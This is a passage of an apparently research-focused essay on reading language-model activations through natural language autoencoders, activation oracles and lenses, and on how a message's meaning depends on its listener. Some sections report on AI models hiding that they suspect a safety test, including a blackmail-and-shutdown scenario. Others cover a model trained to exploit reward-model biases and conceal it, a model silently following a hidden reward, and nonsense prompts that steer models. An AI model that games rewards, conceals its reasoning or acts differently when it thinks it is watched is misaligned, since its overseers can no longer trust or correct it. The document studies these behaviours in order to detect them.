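Another way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

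The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the resulting vectors. They then added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

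Here *α* is the strength of the change, and *h* has its original length. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, because many completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found the planning.

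The experiment shows that the difference between the two descriptions corresponds to something the model uses, but the added vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the edit doesn't mention the answer. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions assigned a reward to even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five of the NLA's descriptions of a single position in the instructions and averaged the resulting vectors. Adding this average made odd answers more common, and was more effective than adding a random vector. The model still always answered with a number.

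This suggests that the descriptions captured the information about the reward before the model chose its number. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. A successful edit also does not show that the rest of a description is true. For example, the description about the rabbit also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

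### Suspecting a test without saying so

Anthropic's safety tests place models in invented situations. In one, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. If a model suspects that the situation is a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

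We can't observe the probability the model assigned to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three comparisons where that probability should differ, and checked whether the descriptions differed too. They took 50 random positions from each transcript of the model's responses and had another model grade the description at each one. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as aware. The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 descriptions.

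The researchers first compared evaluations with ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. Of 50 coding sessions the researchers sampled from inside Anthropic, 2 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

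Next, they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. Adding it increased awareness, as measured by the NLA, on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

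The results agree, but the researchers added the testing vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbaliser may only have been recognising what they had put there. The other two comparisons change the text as well as the model's suspicion, and because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model, it might recognise a benchmark's format for itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than if they asked the model afterwards, because the verbaliser receives one activation, not the whole transcript. They also say the percentages are useful only for comparisons. If the NLA and its grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, with independent errors, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The NLA also misses some awareness, since on the blackmail test it found less than the model expressed openly.

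### Finding a planted objective

A description can also help someone discover things they didn't know to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

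For a more controlled test, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An automated investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

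Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model. The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, though it started as a copy of a model that was. Typically, a successful investigator provoked one of the odd behaviours and found it described as a known bias of reward models.

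An investigator that used the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When investigators could search the text containing the invented documents, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. The researchers had also changed an earlier study's grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model. That seems fair given the aim, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

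### False claims and what the loss rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat throughout training. According to one description, a passage about Korean history mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal records that the passage didn't name. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the text.

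If the loss rewarded truth, false claims should become rarer as the FVE rises. The researchers deleted claims one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but among false claims, removing those that were on topic increased it more than removing unrelated ones. A wrong title from the right dynasty still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. These differences appear only in averages, so the reconstructor can't reliably identify which claims in a single description are false. Repetition provides another useful check, because claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. However, all these checks concern claims about the text, and there is no transcript to compare with a claim about what the model is planning.

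In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a more direct conflict between reconstruction and usefulness. They trained NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions at intervals. All the scores improved at first, but after about 100 steps the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model was solving a mathematics problem or when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. They suggest that the descriptions may drop information that contributes little to reconstruction to make room for information that contributes more.

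Fifty further training steps, in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, reduced the number of false claims. The descriptions became vague when this reward was applied throughout training. The original loss does not measure whether claims are true, so the fix relies on the other model to judge them.

The same study also provides some of the best evidence that the descriptions are informative. Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age group or native language, or a book's period, better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The descriptions gave it usable information that it could not easily extract from the text.

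### Asking questions and listing words

An *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions about an activation instead of describing it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put activations into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered hidden instructions to the model, yes-or-no classifications of a text, and the words just before or after the activation.

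They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one set, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a task about concealed instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Across four tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best method of any kind on three.

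An oracle is in one respect closer to the belief-induction criterion than an NLA is. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" form a distribution, and it can be asked about the speaker's situation instead of the numbers in the vector. But training it requires questions whose answers researchers already know, so its answers to other questions depend on how well it generalises. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

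The question can also suggest an answer. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle might answer yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle might also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Its answer could then be correct but contain only what a reader could have worked out from the transcript.

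The *logit lens* needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its last step. The result is a list of word-pieces, usually cut to the highest-scoring few. We can convert the scores into a probability distribution, so the lens gives something like a belief about what the model would write next if it stopped at that layer. The list can be misleading because an early layer may arrange its information differently from the last one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the *tuned lens* corrects for this by learning a separate linear map for each layer, trained to minimise the KL divergence of the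 model's final predictions from the lens's. This can hide intermediate steps, since the map learns to skip them and predict the final answer.

A planned rhyme is hard for both lenses because "rabbit" is not the next word at the end of the first line. The more recent *Jacobian lens* estimates how an activation affects what the model writes at later positions as well as the next one, but it still lists single word-pieces. If "photo" appears near the top, we can't tell whether it means a photograph or is the beginning of "photoperiodism".

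## How the meaning changes with the listener

Someone who sees "photo" on a list of word-pieces has to complete it from what they already know. A botanist might think of photoperiodism and a journalist of a photograph, and they would form different beliefs about what the model will write. If the meaning of a message is the belief it induces, then what the list means depends on who reads it.

### What a listener model contains

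An ideal listener's belief β depends on how often each speaker state really occurs and on the speaker's real policy. Any other listener *L* has to use its own versions of both:

$$\beta_L(x \mid z, x_b) \propto \hat p_L(z \mid x)\,p_L(x \mid x_b)$$

Here $p_L(x \mid x_b)$ is the listener's prior given its own observation $x_b$, and $\hat p_L(z \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the speaker sending *z* in state *x*. A listener that is wrong about the speaker's policy can do the calculation correctly and still form a false belief.

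A listener that doesn't know the policy can try to work it out by reasoning about the speaker, so we also have to choose how deep this reasoning goes. In the earlier "nearby" example, a literal listener gave the intersection a probability of 0.40, while a listener who considered what else the driver could have said gave it 0.16. The formula also assumes that the listener has enough computing power to apply it. For example, a listener with limited computing power may learn nothing from an encrypted message that a listener with unlimited computing power could decrypt.

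Changing only the listener's prior can change which translation is best. Suppose people say "close" when their car is in the intersection or next to it. They say "moving" when it is in the intersection or farther away, because cars next to the intersection usually have to wait. A network sends a certain vector mainly when its car is in the intersection. One listener is used to busy roads and expects the other car to be waiting next to the intersection, while another is used to empty roads and expects it to be far away.

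| Where the other car is | Chance of the vector | Chance of "close" | Chance of "moving" | Busy-road prior | Empty-road prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the intersection | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Next to it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Farther away | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

For the busy-road listener, the vector leads to probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. "Moving" leads to 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, a divergence of 0.085 nats. The divergence for "close" is 0.232 nats, so "moving" is the best translation. For the empty-road listener, the two divergences are swapped and "close" is the best translation. Each word is misleading about one position, which does little harm if the listener already thought that position unlikely.

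Exact synonyms remain synonyms whatever the listener's prior. If two messages induce the same belief under one prior that rules nothing out, the probability of one is the same multiple of the probability of the other in every state, so they induce the same belief under every other prior too. Listeners who differ only in their priors therefore agree about exact synonyms but can disagree about near-synonyms. Most English translations of a vector are likely to be near-synonyms of it.

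### Five listeners compared

| Listener | Prior | Knowledge of the speaker's policy | Depth of reasoning | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | True frequencies | Complete | Unnecessary, since it knows the policy | Unlimited |
| Typical human | General experience | Good for English, almost none for vectors | Usually a few steps | Limited |
| Network trained with the speaker | Learned from the same situations | Learned through practice | Whatever training produced | Limited by its size |
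| Unrelated model | Learned from its own data | None for these vectors without extra training | Whatever training produced | Limited by its size |
| Speaker's own later layers | Learned from the same data | Learned along with the earlier layers | Whatever training produced | Limited to the remaining layers |

For a language model, knowing the speaker's policy means knowing its weights. Denamganaï points out that someone who knew the weights and had the text could compute every activation, so they would learn nothing new from reading the activations. A less than ideal listener, who doesn't know the weights, can learn more from the activations, including something about the weights themselves, such as a habit the model acquired in fine-tuning.

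People interpret the same words differently depending on who they think is speaking. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) describe a listener's picture of a conversational partner using three parameters. *Identity* covers what the partner is likely to mean and how they are likely to put it, *fidelity* is how reliably their words match what they mean, and *knowledge* is how much the listener thinks they know. In one experiment they review, British listeners who heard "bonnet" in a British accent tended to think of the cover of a car engine, while those who heard it in an American accent more often thought of a hat. In another, listeners who heard "the mother gave the candle the daughter" were more likely to assume a missing "to" if the speaker had a strong foreign accent.

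In the formula, identity affects both the prior and the assumed policy, while low fidelity makes the listener rely more on the prior. An English sentence therefore doesn't induce the same belief in every competent reader. The simulated human in the 2017 experiments, which agreed with real people roughly four times in five, treated every speaker alike. Readers might treat a verbaliser's description as the work of a fluent speaker or of an unreliable instrument, and what they learned from it would differ accordingly.

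A network that trains with a speaker can learn a code that no other agent uses. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compares populations in which every agent both speaks and listens with populations in which half the agents only speak and half only listen. Both kinds learned to communicate, but the divided populations did not settle on a single language, because the listeners learned each speaker's own code. With ten agents, the divided populations took about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, compared with about 500,000 for the others.

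A speaker's own later layers resemble such a partner, but they rarely depend on one activation alone. Denamganaï notes that the next layer also uses activations at earlier positions in the text. We can treat these as the listener's context $x_b$, which explains how the same activation can have different effects in different texts. The later layers also can't receive an English description directly, so we need something like a reconstructor to turn the description into a vector before we can compare its effect with the activation's.

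### Two results about relabelling

An NLA's verbaliser trains with the reconstructor as its listener, but its messages are meant for a human reader. Denamganaï proves two results that show why success with the reconstructor doesn't guarantee success with the human.

Let *V* be the verbaliser and *R* the reconstructor. A *relabelling* σ is a one-to-one map from the set of possible texts onto itself. Applying σ to the pair gives a new verbaliser, which writes σ(*d*) wherever *V* would write *d*, and a new reconstructor, which reverses σ before applying *R*.

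**Reconstruction scores stay the same.** Suppose that *V* responds to an activation *h* by writing *d*. The new verbaliser writes σ(*d*) with the same probability, and the new reconstructor returns

$$R\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(d))\bigr) = R(d)$$

Every activation therefore leads to the same reconstructed vectors with the same probabilities as before, so any score that depends only on the original and reconstructed activations, such as the fraction of variance explained, stays the same.

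**Relabelling the texts is equivalent to changing the reader.** Suppose a reader *M* sees a description *d* and gives each candidate account *c* of the activation a score *M*(*c*; *d*). We test the reader on sets containing one true account and several false ones, and let $J_M(V)$ be the average fraction of false accounts that the true one outscores. Let *M*∘σ be a reader who treats each text *d* as *M* would treat σ(*d*). Then

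$$J_M(\sigma \circ V) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(V)$$

To prove this, suppose again that *V* would write *d*. After relabelling, *M* reads σ(*d*) and gives each account *c* the score *M*(*c*; σ(*d*)). By definition, *M*∘σ gives *c* the same score after reading *d*. The two readers therefore always rank the accounts in the same order, and their averages are equal.

A reader's success therefore stays the same under every relabelling only if it doesn't depend on how the reader interprets the words. For example, suppose the relabelling σ swaps "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" in every description. The reconstruction score doesn't change, but a reader who takes the descriptions as ordinary English will now prefer the false account. A completely random relabelling would leave this reader no better off than if the descriptions were unrelated to the activations.

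An ideal listener who knew about the relabelling would lose no information, because the new verbaliser writes σ(*d*) in exactly the states where the old one wrote *d*. The belief-induction criterion would therefore also accept the relabelled descriptions if the listener's knowledge of English came only from how the verbaliser uses it.

These results concern what a score can guarantee, not what training usually produces. Denamganaï acknowledges that reconstruction and readability may go together in practice. The reconstructor would have to learn to reverse the relabelling, which is easy for a pair of phrases but practically impossible for a random rearrangement of all texts. The warm start and the penalty on unusual text also make a few altered conventions more plausible than a wholly new language. Denamganaï tests for such altered conventions with a reconstructor from a different model family.

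### Private conventions and off-belief learning

Agents that train together on a game often develop private conventions. A common test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colour and number to help each other play cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes such habits as arbitrary handshakes, which fail with people and with agents that trained separately.

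Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, proposed a way to prevent arbitrary conventions. Their agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ that would be best if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen every past action and $\pi_1$ would choose every future one. Usually, $\pi_0$ chooses at random. A random player's decision to hint "blue" gives no information about which card to play, so the partner learns only what the rules guarantee, which is that the indicated cards are blue. Hu and colleagues call this *grounded* information. Because a random player is equally likely to take the action in every state, the action's probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the partner's belief depends only on the prior and what it has observed.

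If τ is everything a player has seen so far, the new policy chooses action *a* with probability

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau) \propto \exp\bigl(Q(a \mid \tau)/T\bigr)$$

where *Q* is the expected reward on these assumptions and *T* controls how often the player chooses actions that look worse. Hu and colleagues prove that each $\pi_0$ and positive *T* lead to exactly one $\pi_1$, for games of limited length in which players take turns. We can see why by working backwards. At the last move, $\pi_0$ fixes the player's belief, so it also fixes the value of each action and hence its probability. The values at the previous move depend only on quantities we have now fixed, and so on back to the start. In ordinary training, beliefs about past actions depend on the policy that the agents are still learning, so several different codes can each be consistent with themselves.

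Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or quit for a reward of 1. Bob can quit for 0.5 or guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Agents that trained together used the light as a code and earned 10. When separately trained agents were paired, about half the pairs had opposite codes and lost 10. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 with any partner.

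Each repetition of the procedure replaces $\pi_0$ with the latest policy and adds one step of reasoning about the other player. Hu and colleagues compare this to the rational speech act model and cite evidence that people usually reason only a few levels deep. The table shows average Hanabi scores, including scores for play with a network that imitates human players. Other-play is an earlier method that stops agents from relying on interchangeable features such as particular colours.

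| Method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (ordinary joint training) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had a different network design, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but a drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is too large to ignore. The off-belief agents also score much lower with the human imitation than with each other, so removing arbitrary conventions isn't enough to make an agent play like a person.

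The method doesn't carry over easily to neuralese. The rules of Hanabi connect the hint "blue" to blue cards, but no rule connects a car's vector to the intersection. A level-1 listener would learn nothing from any vector, and the speaker would have no reason to prefer one vector to another, so listeners at higher levels would learn nothing either. For a verbaliser, $\pi_0$ could perhaps be someone who uses English normally, which would give the verbaliser's words a starting meaning.

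### Prompts that models understand better than people do

Ordinary text can also affect models and people differently. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for nonsense prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model as sensible ones. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to a prompt, then changed another prompt piece by piece to make those answers as probable as possible. This approximately minimises the KL divergence between the two prompts' answer distributions.

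For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 from the original. Given the same 100 answers, GPT-4 generated "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's output improved on it 92% of the time.

If Vicuna is the listener and its answers are the measure, the nonsense string is the better translation, though few English speakers would agree. But the measure counts every difference in the answers, including their style and opening words. Vicuna may have interpreted GPT-4's question correctly and answered it in a different form.

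The strings found by the search with Vicuna also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave them to fourteen models, including Vicuna, and asked GPT-4 to judge whether the answers fitted the original prompts. GPT-4 gave the top rating to more than half of the answers from every model except Claude 3 Haiku, for which it gave the top rating to 36 out of 100.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similar strings for short passages. When given these strings instead of normal text, five models not used in the search kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on questions about invented facts and 61.6% on easy mathematics problems. However, the search started from the original words in shuffled order, and models could answer many questions from the shuffled words alone. Their average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 0.27 with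 shuffled text, 0.54 with the final strings and 0.88 with normal text.

People can learn to read these prompts to some extent. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 of them for the model Pythia-6.9B. They could delete about 20% of the word-pieces without changing the model's output, and could replace some others with unrelated ones. The last piece mattered most and often led naturally into the output. The researchers then looked at both prompt and output and marked the pieces that seemed important. The marked pieces had a median of 2 workable replacements, compared with 15 for the rest, so the judgements were informative. Some of the difference between the human and the machine listener therefore comes from the human's lack of practice.

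### Numbers that affect some models more than others

Evil twins work on many models, but other messages have a much stronger effect on models related to the one that wrote them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025 (described in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). A teacher model that prefers a certain animal, such as owls, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest, and the student often develops the same preference. They found this when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not when they came from different ones. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student with the same starting weights as the teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns from the teacher's outputs.

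Tang and colleagues later found weaker effects between different models. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in different orders, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Some partly trained models also worked better as teachers than as students, so the effect depends on how receptive the listener is as well as on how closely it resembles the speaker.

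Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained two larger models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

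One explanation is that the preference acts like a direction added to the model's activations, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that such a direction predicts numbers from the model it came from better than those from another model. On this explanation, a different listener responds weakly because parts of the direction are specific to the original model.

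A message's meaning also depends on the listener's context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual one. Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect was an artefact of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that restricts how a model's weights can change. That now looks wrong, because Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both produced the effect without LoRA, although Feng and colleagues needed far more data.

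It is less clear that the numbers *mean* something different to each model. An ideal listener who knew how the teacher writes with and without its preference could infer the preference from enough number sequences. The student starts to prefer cats, but it needn't form any belief about the teacher. So subliminal learning is strong evidence that a message's effects depend on the listener, but weaker evidence that the beliefs it induces do.

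### Knowledge that the listener adds

A listener can also get the right answer without learning it from the message. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers from two methods older than NLAs contain *privileged* information, which someone can get only by looking inside the model under study. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into a model as it processes a prompt, and needs no extra training if the model is reading its own activations. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

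In a repeat of a standard test, with questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38% with Llama-3.1-8B. The same model also scored 64% when it received only the question and the original text, without activations. The test can therefore show, at most, that a verbaliser learned from an activation what the text said.

Li and colleagues then invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained the model under study on their biographies. When the attributes matched what one might guess from a person's name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, even though the model under study had learned them.

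Finally, they trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts and gave it activations from a model that had never seen them. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. A verbaliser that reported only information from the other model should have scored close to zero. The verbaliser seems to have recognised the names and supplied the facts itself, though some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values.

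In Bayesian terms, these verbalisers were relying on their priors. That isn't irrational, but it means an accurate description needn't be evidence about the activation. Comparing the answers with and without the activation, as Li and colleagues did in their first test, helps to separate what the message contributed from what the listener already believed. An unrelated verbaliser would make the two easier to tell apart, but so far such verbalisers have worked badly. A Ministral model that Li and colleagues trained to read Llama's activations scored between 0% and 20% on the six types of question in the standard test.

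### Relativism or a privileged listener

A relativist would expect these results, because on that view a message has meaning only for a particular listener. Denamganaï attributes to Lewis the related idea that a signal's meaning is only the convention that a pair of players settles on. For the relativist, the string about "stars efect" is a request to describe star formation to Vicuna and close to gibberish to us, and neither Vicuna nor we are mistaken. Meaning is still not a matter of opinion, because whether two messages match for a listener has a definite answer once we specify that listener's prior, assumed policy, depth of reasoning and computing power.

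Relativism leaves too little room for misunderstanding, as with the monkey that misread an alarm call. If one engineer reads a vector as "in the intersection" and another reads it as "far away", they seem to disagree, but a relativist has to say that each reading is correct for the engineer who made it. The relativist could reasonably reply that at least one engineer has a false belief about when the network sends the vector. But the relativist would then be judging both engineers by the network's actual policy, and no longer treating all listeners as equal.

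We could instead choose one listener whose beliefs define the meaning. The ideal Bayesian makes no mistakes about the policy, but it would find meaning in information that the rest of the network ignores. Its prior also depends on which situations we count, since a model may meet different ones in training and in use. Choosing the speaker's partner or its later layers would tie meaning to what affects behaviour, but it would also treat any private convention or misreading they had learned as correct. Off-belief learning suggests a listener who accepts only grounded information, but every vector would then mean the same to it. An ordinary person, for whom the translation is written, would also learn nothing from a vector without help, so its best match would be an equally uninformative phrase such as "hello".

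The 2017 method suggests a compromise, a listener that in effect understands both the vectors as the network uses them and the phrases as people use them. Such a listener would notice if a verbaliser had swapped "open" and "closed". But the listener is hypothetical, and someone still has to choose its prior and the people whose English it understands. In the example of the two roads, that choice determines whether the vector is translated as "moving" or "close". A translator could repeat the calculation with several plausible priors and put more trust in a phrase that is the best match under all of them. If people also said "crossing" in the same states where the network sends the vector, that phrase would be the best match on both roads.

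## Whether the readings are true of the model

An English description of an activation can lead a listener to the right internal state while misdescribing what that state does, just as "the man drinking a martini" can lead a listener to the right man even if he is drinking water. Choosing a better listener doesn't remove the problem. For a reading to be faithful, its claims must also be true of the state and of its role in the computation.

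### Identifying a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score measures only how well a description identifies an activation. They imagine an internal state that becomes active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description that mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can use the words to work out roughly which activation to rebuild, and the added explanation may contribute nothing. Deleting the explanation, or replacing it with the claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed the rebuilt vector.

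They compare this with a test that a false explanation could fail. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced this component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had found the components in a more readable imitation of the network, but the original network produced the changed answer.

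Suppose an NLA describes the Texas state as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". To simplify, Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two phrases have in common, so both get the same score. Only "the state where Dallas is" helps a reader see how the model got from the question to the answer, and even then the reader has to infer that the model used Dallas to reach Texas. The belief-induction criterion has the same weakness if the listener's belief is only about which state the model represents. The criterion could distinguish the phrases only if the possible speaker states included different ways of reaching the answer.

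Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can steer the model, as when "mouse" replaced "rabbit" in a planned rhyme, but they argue that these results don't support the score. The new word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. Researchers learn what the resulting state does by steering the model and watching its output, and a misleading word for the same region would have scored just as well.

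This seems right about the score, but it gives the descriptions a lot of credit. If changing "reward" to "penalty" shifts the model's choices in the predicted direction, we have some evidence that the original word was accurate, whatever the score was. But this is evidence only about the edited words, and it doesn't show what kind of state they describe. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might respond to the added vector much as it would to a prompt mentioning a penalty, which would show that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief. They make a similar point about models that seem to suspect they are being tested. The experiments show that some state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that tracked only an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would have differed in the same way.

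### Line-ups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï measured how well readers of NLA descriptions can tell a true account from a false one. The activations came from near the end of real conversations with chatbots, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. Other researchers had already released an NLA for each model.

A language model read each conversation and wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of that account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". An altered version was kept only if a judge with the transcript preferred the true account whichever came first. Testing both orders was necessary because the judge tended to favour the first account it saw.

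A reader's score is the average share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing should give 0.5. However, the editing can leave traces that reveal the true account without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and used that score as a baseline:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

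For example, a language-model judge that read Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615, compared with a baseline of 0.563. This gain is 12% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score.

In an easier test, the rival accounts were true of other conversations, so the reader only had to identify the right conversation. For Qwen, almost every method of reading the descriptions or activations gained between 58% and 74%. The table shows the raw scores on this test and the gains on the harder one, with the true account in its original wording and in a paraphrase.

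| Reader (Qwen) | Evidence | Identifying the conversation | Gain on truth | Gain on truth, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge | Description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor | Description | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | Description | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

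Denamganaï used a reconstructor as a reader by having it turn the description and each account into vectors, then comparing the vectors' directions. The reconstructor's gain almost vanished when the true account was paraphrased, so it had probably come from the wording, while the judge's small gain remained. With Gemma's descriptions, the judge's gain about doubled to around 25%, still far below what was possible with the transcript.

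The transcript was bound to do at least as well as the descriptions here. Let *Y* be whether an account is true, *T* the transcript, *h* the activation and *d* the description. If the transcript settles *Y*, then by the data processing inequality

$$I(Y; d) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; T) = H(Y)$$

where *I* is Shannon information and *H* is the initial uncertainty. An NLA therefore can't reveal anything about these accounts that the transcript doesn't contain. The transcript judge also had an advantage, since a similar judge had already removed the rivals it found convincing. But a small model trained only to recognise whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, and just 7% from the descriptions, which could have been chance. The claims were therefore plain enough in the original text.

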